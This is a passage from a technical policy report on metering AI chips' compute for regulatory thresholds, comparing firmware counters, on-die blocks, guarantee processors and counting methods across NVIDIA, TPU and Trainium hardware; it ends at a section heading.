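**Firmware.** An NVIDIA GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on the same piece of silicon as its matrix units. These processors manage the chip, and one group of them can access everything in it, including the memory controllers. A firmware update could therefore turn the existing counters into a meter for operations, memory traffic and link traffic without new hardware. The chip checks for the maker's signature before running firmware, which blocks altered versions, but physical attacks during start-up can defeat this check on some devices. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that proprietary firmware on a proprietary chip counts correctly.

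Ansari considers reusing existing counters the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering. He recommends this approach for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers, and a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure when more is at stake.

A new circuit on the die could count matrix instructions and keep the total in a dedicated register. An attacker would need specialised equipment to alter signals that never leave the silicon, and because the meter would be built into the chip, nobody could divert chips from the factory before it was fitted. Silicon area is a minor obstacle. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads up to 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million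 of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Besides counting, each block can stop part of the chip when an authorised allowance of computation runs out.

The drawback is that the AI chip's maker has to design the block, and a verifier who distrusts the maker has to examine it. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the block separate from the rest of the chip so that its design can be public while the maker's other designs stay secret. A meter on the die also cannot show which other chips were working on the same run.

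**A separate guarantee processor** can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip and open to inspection, and a third party could build it. How much it can measure depends on how it connects to the chip. It might plug into a spare PCIe slot and read HBM directly, which NVIDIA supports for other companies' devices. But the data would pass through several components, and an attacker might use any of them to fake it. The confidential mode also blocks this kind of access. A prototype instead measures the chip's power at high resolution, though its sensors have errors.

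Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip, which they call an interlock. There it can reliably record everything that goes in and out without needing to see inside the chip. But the multiplications happen inside the chip, so to count them the guarantee processor has to either rely on the chip's own counters or work out the number from the program and check that the chip really ran it. One way to check is to repeat a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that repeating the work of one SM on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

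An interlock also has to handle the chip's data rates. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its HBM, 900 GB per second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, and 128 GB per second with the rest of the server and the wider network. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would let guarantee processors on different chips trust what they receive, and would take roughly 3% of the H100's computing power. Encrypting all HBM traffic would take about 11%.

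The network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is easier to replace than anything on the GPU, and Amazon already uses its own cards with NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Current cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle up to 100 GB per second. That is about 3% of the traffic between an H100 and its memory, and the card cannot measure arithmetic directly.

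The network card records which servers exchange data. This helps identify which chips belong to the same run, which a meter on the die cannot do. In the reference run, each copy of the model occupies 128 chips, or 16 servers of eight, so much of the communication would cross the network cards. In racks that join 72 chips by NVLink, more of it would stay inside the rack, where the cards could not record it.

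### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in guarantee hardware to displace older chips in frontier AI development. One to four years of that is a rough guess at how long makers need to change all their leading designs. The remaining 2.7 to 3.9 years come from Epoch AI's data on how quickly each new NVIDIA generation overtakes the stock of earlier ones. If makers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if computing capacity grew more slowly, because older chips would remain a larger share of the total.

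Even this estimate is optimistic for a fixed legal threshold. Frontier runs keep growing, so older chips may no longer matter there but still be able to train a model that the law covers. About 800 chips like those in the reference run, working at 40% of their peak for a year, would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and about 8,000 would reach California's 10^26. A regulator who relied only on meters in new chips would need another way to account for the old ones for many years.

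Firmware and replacement network cards could arrive sooner than a new block on the die, because they can go into existing data centres. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. A new block could hardly meet that target now.

### Moves by NVIDIA and Congress in late 2026

The most concrete steps by late 2026 concerned where chips are, because the United States wants to stop smuggling to China. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the purpose is to prove where the chips are. NVIDIA had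 earlier presented the service as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

Although the aim is location, the agent's documented readings include matrix-unit activity, memory activity, link traffic and energy. A requirement to install it could therefore give NVIDIA much of the data needed to estimate compute at these companies, but there would be the same doubts about whether an operator could alter the readings.

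The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have ended up somewhere they are not allowed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which periodic inspections could be enough to meet this requirement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the bill was set to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

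The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the chip-tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

One version of the bill comes closer to metering. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have a year to study further security methods, including "workload verification", and could then require suitable ones within two years. The summary does not define the term, which could mean anything from counting operations to identifying what a chip is running. If Congress kept this provision and passed the bill in December 2026, a requirement could follow by the end of 2029.

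## Peak speed times active time, or a count of operations performed

A meter can work out how much arithmetic a chip has done from time, busy cycles or instructions. Each successive method is more accurate but requires the verifier to trust more circuitry.

| Method | Formula | What the chip records |
|---|---|---|
| Peak bound | peak rate × active time | time in which the chip was not idle |
| Active-cycle estimate | matrix units' active cycles × operations per cycle | cycles in which the matrix units were active |
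| Operation count | instructions executed × operations per instruction, added up over all kinds of instruction | a separate tally for each kind of instruction |

### The peak bound

The peak bound is the hardware formula with utilisation set to 100%. For the reference run it gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.5 times the true figure.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The reference run uses 77% of the cap in total. But its peak bound passes the cap after 36 days, when the chips have performed only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier would have to flag an honest operator. To keep the reading under the cap for the whole run, the operator would need a utilisation of at least 77%, but large runs typically reach 30 to 50%.

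The bound is also too loose for the European rules. A developer that reported it would stay within the European Commission's 30% margin of error only at a utilisation of 70% or more.

An operator can hardly do more computation than the bound indicates, because no way of arranging the work makes a chip exceed its peak, provided the peak covers every unit that can do arithmetic. The verifier needs only a trusted clock and a circuit that detects when the chip is idle. Petrie and Aarne require guarantee hardware to keep accurate time, and they list total clock cycles among the things such hardware could check without changing the developer's program. Like any single total, active time also reveals very little about the user's work.

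The idle detector is the weaker of the two parts because someone has to define "idle". NVIDIA's SM activity reading counts time spent waiting for data as active, so a detector based on it would deduct the hours when a chip had no work, for example after a crash, but not the many short waits within a training step. A verifier who distrusts the detector can instead count all wall-clock time from the start of the run to its end. This gives a higher reading but requires no information from inside the chip.

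### Utilisation in real runs

The bound is twice the true figure at 50% utilisation and five times the true figure at 20%. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calls the same quantity, model FLOP divided by utilisation, "peak-equivalent hardware compute", and shows that using it instead of plain FLOP can change comparisons between training runs.

The largest set of recent figures comes from NVIDIA. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, examined 608 training jobs that one of the company's research groups ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Mean utilisation was 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56% for its language models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pre-training a mixture-of-experts model, or 18% including the time spent warming up after restarts.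 *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports a measured 1.43% for a recommender model, a type that does little matrix multiplication.

| Training | Chips | Utilisation | Peak bound ÷ model FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Reference run | 16,000 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, jobs on 1,024 chips | H100 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, all 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% | 4.0 |
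| Beam, pre-training | B300 | 21% | 4.8 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, jobs on 5,888 chips | H100 | 13.6% | 7.4 |
| *EvoSkillRec* | 6 A800 | 1.43% | 70 |

Mixture-of-experts models tend to be near the lower end of the range for language models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), also from NVIDIA, attributes this to communication. The chips have to send each token to wherever its sub-networks are stored, and each token requires too little arithmetic to keep the chips busy during the transfer.

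Beam shows how this could matter for a legal threshold. Its pre-training used 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, a third of the EU's threshold. At 18% utilisation, peak speed times active time gives an upper bound of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the threshold. The bound is even looser for RL, which Reflection AI ran on 10,500 chips for four weeks. If all of them were active throughout and had the same peak rate as the pre-training chips, the bound for this stage alone is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for RL, the chips would have performed between 3 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

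Training in 8-bit or 4-bit formats widens the gap between peak and actual speed, because the peak rises more. On NVIDIA's GB200, peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and four times as high for 4-bit numbers. For large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues measured speedups of about 1.8 and 3.4 times. In a full training run, the gain can disappear. They followed a mixture-of-experts run on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. Its developers sometimes switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone, and the speed in FLOP/s stayed roughly the same.

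A limit based on the peak bound therefore favours developers with good engineers. Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 50% utilisation could train a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but one with 20% utilisation would have to stop at 10^25. The difference in utilisation is sometimes due to a mistake. A robotics group at NVIDIA had left a debugging option on in its training software, and removing it raised utilisation on 256 H100s by a factor of 2.5. With the option on, the peak bound for the same training would have been 2.5 times as high.

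### Which peak?

A chip has several peak rates, and the wrong one can make the bound far too high or, worse, too low.

The biggest differences are between number formats. An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 × 10^12 with 8-bit ones. A verifier who can't tell which format a program used has to assume the faster one. That raises the bound for the reference run to 1.9 × 10^26, five times the true figure. Using the 16-bit peak instead would be unsafe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that 4-bit training can exceed 100% utilisation when measured against that peak, so a bound calculated from it could be lower than the real total.

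Makers also advertise rates for sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip can skip them. These rates are twice those for ordinary, dense matrices. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides the rating of a 72-chip rack by 72, and then by two, to get the dense 16-bit peak of one chip. Using the sparse rate would double the bound by counting multiplications that the chip skipped.

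Using the wrong clock speed causes a smaller error. The H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training, while most of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz. The units perform 4,096 FLOP per cycle in each of 132 SMs, which at 1,830 MHz gives the published 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Using 1,980 MHz instead would make the bound 8% too high. According to Pedersen and colleagues, no public document gives a separate matrix-unit clock for the GB200.

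Chips also slow down to stay within power and temperature limits. During a long series of large multiplications, Pedersen and colleagues saw an H100's clock vary between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz, with a mean of 1,352. At that mean, the chip can't exceed 74% of its rated peak. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives two utilisation figures for the same training: 56% of the rated peak, and 70% of 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the highest rate it lists as achievable on an H100. The achievable rate is a fairer baseline but not a safe upper bound, since an operator with better cooling or software might exceed it.

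Counting clock cycles instead of seconds would solve both clock problems. An H100 performs at most 132 × 4,096 = 540,672 FLOP per cycle in 16-bit formats at any clock speed, so the bound falls when the chip slows down. The meter would have to count cycles of the matrix units' own clock.

A foreign verifier may not trust the data sheet, because the chipmaker could be helping the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest testing the chips against known reference chips or, for more precision, removing a chip's layers and scanning its circuits.

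### Counting active cycles

Counting only the cycles in which the matrix units are active removes most of the overcount, because time spent waiting for memory or other chips no longer adds to the total. In the reference run, a chip with the H100's matrix units would need about 4.4 × 10^15 active cycles to perform its 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Pedersen and colleagues tested this idea as a way to find waste in NVIDIA's data centres. They estimated utilisation without knowledge of the model by multiplying the chip's matrix-unit activity by the ratio of its current clock speed to its maximum. Their clock readings were momentary samples, which added a little noise, but a running total of active cycles would not need clock readings.

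Padding makes the estimate slightly high. Software cuts large matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which the chip multiplies like any other numbers. For matrices at least 4,096 wide, padding added 2 to 5% on average and 12% at most. For matrices under 512 wide, which are rare in the training of large models, it could add more than 50%. In the reference run, padding of 2 to 12% would give a reading of 3.9 to 4.3 × 10^25, still below the 5 × 10^25 cap.

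In 3,500 controlled tests on the H100 and GB200, each a multiplication of known size, the average error was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points of utilisation, depending on the chip and the format. Correcting for padding reduced it to about one point or less.

The results for real training were less consistent. Over the 608 jobs, the counters and the developers' software gave almost the same mean utilisation, 25.0% and 25.1%, but for individual jobs they differed by 6.2 points on average, about a quarter of the mean. Pedersen and colleagues traced the worst cases to Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, which had used the wrong formula for two new model designs. For one job it reported a utilisation of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. With the right formula, the software's figure fell to 18%. A developer who relied on the original figure could have unknowingly declared three times the true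 compute.

Software errors do not explain all of the differences, though. After the correction, the counters' figure for that job was still 39% above the software's. When Pedersen and colleagues left out the 82 affected jobs, the two figures still differed by more than 10 points in one in six of the others. Agreement was much better for large jobs, which matter most for a threshold. On 768 chips or more, the average difference was between 2 and 12% of the software's figure, depending on the size of the job, which is well within the Commission's 30%. But nobody in these tests was trying to get a low reading, so the results are little evidence of how the meter would perform against a dishonest operator.

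A more serious problem for a meter is that NVIDIA's activity reading doesn't depend on the number format. This is convenient for monitoring efficiency, but a chip performs twice as many operations per active cycle in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If the verifier had to assume 8-bit numbers throughout, the reference run's active cycles would convert to at least 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator would be over the cap again. On a chip with the GB200's 4-bit mode, the figure would be 1.5 × 10^26.

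Separate counters for each format would solve this, and some already exist. *Penrose* (2025), a paper on profiling GPUs, lists one A100 counter for cycles with floating-point matrix instructions and another for cycles with integer ones. In their controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues used a developer tool that counts matrix operations by format. A meter would need to run such counters continuously.

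The rule would also have to define "active" precisely. NVIDIA's documentation equates 100% activity with one matrix instruction every other cycle. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked about two readings in the same tool, "Pipe Tc Cycles Active" and "Pipe Tensor Cycles Active". NVIDIA describes them only as covering different sets of instructions on different pipelines.

### Counting executed operations

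An operation count adds up the instructions the chip executes. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, checked its calculations this way with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute. Additions and multiplications count as one FLOP each, and a fused multiply-add, which does both in one instruction, counts as two. Matrix instructions count as many more, depending on their shape. On the V100, one instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices, which takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 FLOP. The A100's standard instruction uses a narrower matrix and performs 4,096 FLOP. *Pagoda* counted every matrix instruction as 2,048 FLOP, which works only if they all have the same shape.

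Counting operations is the fairest of the three methods because two developers who run the same instructions get the same reading, even if one needs twice as many chip-hours. The reading doesn't change if a developer leaves a debugging option on by mistake, the network is slow, or a chip lowers its clock speed.

But the verifier has to trust much more circuitry. In each of the chip's SMs, the meter must identify the shape and format of every matrix instruction and whether it skips zeros. It also needs the right multiplier for every combination. The H100 introduced larger matrix instructions and the Blackwell generation introduced another family, so the list of multipliers would have to change with each generation. If one multiplier were too low, an operator could favour that instruction and some of the arithmetic would go uncounted.

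An exact count still includes padding. The verifier would need the matrix dimensions to remove it, and those could reveal the model's design. For most purposes it seems better to accept a reading a few per cent too high. Even the count for each format may be sensitive, so the chip should report only the combined total.

Petrie and Aarne's interlock could instead calculate the count from the program. Pedersen and colleagues showed that such a calculation can be accurate to within 1,000 FLOP, using the tile sizes included in the names of NVIDIA's fastest multiplication kernels. For comparison, multiplying two 4,096-wide matrices takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. They couldn't do this for other kernels, whose names leave out some of the sizes. NVIDIA's library also sometimes performs a calculation in a different format from the one the programmer chose, so the verifier would have to look at the kernels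 that actually ran.

Counting active cycles separately for each format looks like the best compromise. The meter would need only a few counters and one multiplier per format, and the verifier can check the multipliers against the chip's peak rate. If the matrix units are active but running below full speed, the reading will be too high rather than too low, as a limit requires. A small margin for error should still be allowed, because the padding-corrected estimates on the GB200 were about one point too low, probably because of how the tool sampled the counters.

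### Accounting for chip-hours

Active time can also be useful without the peak bound. In compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues define it, the verifier measures how many hours the chips were active and checks how many of those hours the operator's declared work accounts for. The measurements can come from outside the chip, such as from electricity meters on the servers' power supply. Cameras and tamper-evident packaging can protect the meters.

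Baker and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to assume that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The reference run took 26.7 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, the declared 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP account for 21.3 million of them. In the other 5.3 million, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 undeclared FLOP at the same utilisation, just short of the EU's threshold. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, the declared work accounts for all the chip-hours. But an operator that secretly reached 50% could finish that work in 21.3 million chip-hours and use the other 5.3 million for hidden training.

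A good estimate of achievable utilisation is therefore essential, and Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%. Software can narrow this range. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* presents a tool that takes a description of the model and the hardware, lists the possible ways to divide the work among the chips, and predicts the utilisation of each. Honest operators may still fall short of the highest predicted utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help them become more efficient, perhaps with compensation for the technology this would involve sharing.

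The other way is to accept an hour as explained if the chip's power draw or data traffic matched the pattern expected from the declared work. This doesn't require guessing utilisation, but an operator might be able to compress the work into fewer hours while keeping the pattern.

With either method, the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this a "non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying a chip's work, and it becomes harder as data centres grow. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. A site with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, like Colossus 2, has 1.1 billion chip-hours in a month, so the run would take up only 0.6% of them. Assuming 41% utilisation when the true figure was 40% would leave 2.4% of the hours unexplained, enough for almost four such runs. A run of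 10^26 FLOP would take up about 6%, and the verifier could rule it out only with a utilisation estimate accurate to within two or three percentage points.

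## Which parts of the chip an operation counter must cover

A counter of operations or active cycles misses any arithmetic done in parts of the chip it isn't connected to. An operator could move work there deliberately to hide it, or by accident when a software update switches to a new number format. The faster the uncovered part is, the more this matters.

### The units in an H100

Each of the H100's 132 SMs contains matrix units, general floating-point lanes, integer lanes and special-function units. A lane is a simple circuit that works on individual numbers rather than grids of them. Special-function units calculate functions such as exponentials and reciprocals. The table shows how many operations each type of unit could perform across 16,000 H100s running at peak speed for the 69 days of the reference run.

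| Unit and format | Peak per chip (10^12 operations/s) | Most it could add in 69 days |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, 8-bit floating point | 1,979 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit integer | 1,979 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 989 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Matrix units, 64-bit | 67 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| General lanes, 16-bit | 134 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| General lanes, 32-bit | 67 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Integer lanes, 32-bit | 34 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
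| Special-function units | 4 | 4.0 × 10^23 |

The rates for the matrix units and lanes come from a table by Lockwood. The last row assumes a clock of 1,980 MHz and takes its rate of 16 results per cycle in each SM from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*. A chip can't reach all these peak rates at once, because the units share the circuits that issue instructions.

A meter that covered 16-bit matrix instructions but not 8-bit ones could miss almost twice as many operations as California's threshold. Even the 16-bit general lanes could perform enough operations to exceed the EU's threshold. Early specifications are unreliable for these calculations. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, it gave a preliminary rate of 120 × 10^12 operations per second for the 16-bit lanes, 10% below the later figure.

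### The case for metering only the matrix units

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of a language model's floating-point operations. They cite two earlier papers for this figure, one on optical hardware and one on generating text with long contexts, so it does not come from a survey of training runs.

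Matrix multiplication probably accounts for a much higher share of operations in large models. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a series of matrix multiplications with element-wise operations in between, which change each number in a list separately. In a model with a width of 16,000, each token is represented by a list of 16,000 numbers, and multiplying that list by a square weight matrix takes 2 × 16,000 × 16,000 = 5.1 × 10^8 FLOP. Ten element-wise operations on the result add 160,000 FLOP, or 0.03%.

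Attention also needs an exponential for each pair of tokens it compares. With 128 numbers per attention head, a common choice, the matrix multiplications for that pair take 512 FLOP, so the exponential adds 0.2%. The optimiser does perhaps 20 operations per parameter at each step, compared with 96 million (6 × 16 million) other operations per parameter in the reference run.

If the developer is honest, a meter on the matrix units alone should therefore miss less than 1% of all operations, which is within the European Commission's 30% margin of error.

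A dishonest operator could run the multiplications on the general lanes instead of the matrix units, but 16-bit work on an H100 would then take 7.4 times as long. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips would need 135 days to reach 10^25 FLOP on the general lanes, compared with 18 days on the matrix units. A company would be unlikely to accept that delay, but a government determined to hide a run might.

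Training on the 32-bit lanes instead of the matrix units sacrifices more speed on newer chips. Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, was in full production by November 2026. NVIDIA rates Rubin's 32-bit lanes at 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s and its matrix units at 17,500 × 10^12 in 8-bit formats, about 135 times as high. But data centres have also grown, while the legal thresholds are fixed. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 40,000 Rubin chips. Their 32-bit lanes alone could perform 10^25 FLOP in 22 days at peak speed.

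Operations on integer lanes are harder to count sensibly. Every program uses these lanes for bookkeeping, such as calculating memory addresses and keeping track of loops, which isn't training in itself. The number of instructions also depends on the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip. NVIDIA says an integer division can become up to 20 instructions, but the compiler replaces it with a single shift when the divisor is a known power of two. California's law includes integer operations but doesn't specify whether bookkeeping counts. Counting only integer multiplications and multiply-adds would exclude most of the bookkeeping and still cover any attempt to train on these lanes.

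### New formats and emulation

The formats that matter change from one generation to the next, as the dense peak rates of four NVIDIA chips show.

| Dense peak (10^15 operations/s) | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, 4-bit floating point | – | 9 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit floating point | 1.98 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit integer | 1.98 | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
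| Matrix units, 16-bit | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| General lanes, 32-bit | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The B200 and B300 are both Blackwell chips, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia reduced 8-bit integer and 64-bit performance on the B300 to make 4-bit operations faster. A coverage list written for the H100 would have put 8-bit integers near the top and left out 4-bit numbers, which the H100's matrix units don't support. Used on Rubin, that list would miss the chip's fastest format.

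Developers train in 4-bit formats, as in the GB200 run that Pedersen and colleagues followed, and NVIDIA publishes a separate 4-bit training rate for Rubin. NVIDIA's cuts to 8-bit integer speed suggest it expects little demand for integer training on its newest chips.

Integer matrix units still need a counter, because software can use one format to do another's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes two such methods in cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix multiplication. One splits each 32-bit number into three 16-bit numbers and multiplies each part of one number by each part of the other, so one multiplication becomes nine. A meter would count all nine. This overcount would not hide a training run that exceeds a limit, but it would make a weather centre's 32-bit calculations look nine times as large.

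The other method, the Ozaki scheme, reproduces 64-bit floating-point multiplication on Blackwell's 8-bit integer units. By default, cuBLAS examines the input and switches to the integer units when that is faster and at least as accurate, so a user may not know which units did the work. A meter limited to floating-point formats would not count the multiplications done on the integer units.

NVIDIA's examples are scientific programs, such as simulations of materials. But if integer instructions can match 64-bit accuracy, they can in principle also do the much less precise arithmetic of training, with fewer instructions per multiplication. The integer units on the H100 and B200 are as fast as the 8-bit floating-point units, so a counter that left them out would have a serious gap on those chips.

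The format used for emulation can also change. NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* says that Rubin produces 64-bit matrix results through several passes over lower-precision matrix units, at up to 200 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Rubin's 8-bit integer peak is 250 × 10^12 operations per second, too low for several passes at that speed, so most of the operations must use some other format.

### TPUs and Trainium

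A rule that covered only NVIDIA's chips would miss a large part of frontier AI. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake.

Both chips use systolic arrays, which are grids of cells that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running sum and pass data to their neighbours. This makes peak rates easy to calculate. A grid of 128 × 128 cells performs 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 FLOP per cycle, so a meter could count the cycles in which the grid is active and multiply by that number.

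Separate vector and scalar units do the element-wise work. A single row of 128 lanes that each did one multiply-add per cycle would have 1/128 of the grid's speed, although a real chip may have several rows. The counter must therefore cover much the same parts as on NVIDIA's chips, with first priority given to the grid in every number format and second priority to the vector units.

### Arithmetic outside the chip

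Some switches also do arithmetic. When the copies of a model combine their results at the end of a step, each chip normally receives numbers from other chips and adds them up. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can do part of this addition as the data pass through, and a counter on the AI chip can't record it.

The network switches do a tiny share of the arithmetic. NVIDIA gives 14.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each tray of switches in a Rubin rack, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s for in-network computing, which matches nine trays. The rack's 72 chips have an 8-bit peak of 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times as much. In the reference run, combining the results of 125 copies of the model takes 124 additions per parameter at each step. Over a million steps, that is 5 × 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the run.

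The rack's 36 CPUs could do more. Each has 88 cores, and each core has six 128-bit vector units that can handle 8-bit numbers. If the CPUs ran at 3 GHz, together they would reach about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 0.14% of the AI chips' peak.

Leaving out separate inference chips would be a bigger omission. NVIDIA sells racks of its Groq 3 LPX accelerators to generate tokens alongside Rubin. A developer could use them to generate RL rollouts, which make up 7% of the Commission's total in the extended reference run. Inference chips therefore need their own meters if a rule counts rollouts.

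### How to add unlike operations

A meter that covers several formats needs a rule for combining their operation counts. The simplest rule is to count every operation equally, which matches the EU's and California's thresholds.

US export controls, as revised in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), weight operations by bit length instead. They rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its peak rate in 10^12 operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, for whichever format gives the highest result. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Scores can also be added up over a shipment. One licence exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single customer, or about 1,700 H100s.

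TPP measures a chip's speed, but a meter could apply the same weights to the operations it counts. Suppose a developer repeats the reference run with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 4-bit formats, 1.2 × 10^25 in 8-bit and 2.4 × 10^24 in 16-bit. The table compares this with the same run done entirely in 16-bit formats. Under the bit-length rule, a 16-bit operation counts as one.

| Method (totals in 10^24) | All 16-bit | Mixed formats |
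|---|---|---|
| Count equally | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Weight by bit length | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| Report separately | 38.4 in 16-bit | 24 in 4-bit, 12 in 8-bit, 2.4 in 16-bit |

The mixed run would exceed a cap of 2 × 10^25 if all operations counted equally, but not if they were weighted by bit length. Separate totals don't determine whether the run complies until someone decides how to combine them. A bit-weighted cap also has to state its unit, because if an 8-bit operation counted as one, the mixed run would total 2.88 × 10^25 and exceed the same cap.

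If operations are weighted by bits, NVIDIA's existing activity reading would be enough on the H100. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each counts half as much, so an active cycle adds the same amount in either format. On Rubin, an active cycle adds the same amount in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, but less than half as much in 16-bit formats.

For a limit on training, counting every operation equally, whatever its bit width, still seems better. Developers use 4-bit formats because they expect the model to be nearly as good as it would be with 16-bit formats. A bit-weighted cap would let them perform four times as many operations after switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, loosening the limit just as chips became faster. Bit weighting is more suitable for measuring how much of a data centre's capacity the operator used.

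The weights given to different number formats can also become outdated. An older US measure for supercomputers counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so nearly all AI training would score zero. If the chip kept a separate tally for each format and combined them only when reporting, lawmakers could change the weights without new counting circuits.

### Do skipped zeros count?

In the usual pattern for sparse matrices, 2:4 structured sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip multiplies only the other two and gets the same result as if it had done all four multiplications.

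On some newer chips, the advertised sparse rate is less than twice the dense rate. For 4-bit numbers, the B300's sparse rate is 1.33 times its dense rate. Rubin's 4-bit inference rate, which is sparse, is 1.43 times its dense training rate. A verifier who halved Rubin's sparse rate to estimate its dense peak would get 25 × 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 35 × 10^15.

Rubin also makes sparsity easier to use. ServeTheHome reports that the chip can skip values that are only close to zero, and that NVIDIA says most models can use this feature without changes or further training. Developers turn it on with a setting in their inference software, so for now it mainly affects rollouts and synthetic data rather than weight updates. If the developer in the extended reference run generated all its rollouts this way and the chip skipped half the multiplications, the count would fall by 1.6 × 10^24, or 3% of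 the Commission's total.

A limit is safer if the meter includes operations that the chip skips, although the laws refer to operations, which suggests that skipped ones don't count. The meter would then use the full size of the matrices in each instruction, so any error would be an overcount, and changing a software setting wouldn't lower the reading. Counting skipped operations would also avoid a privacy problem on chips that skip zeros wherever they occur, since a count of only the multiplications performed would depend on the user's data.

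### The minimum list, and what it would cost

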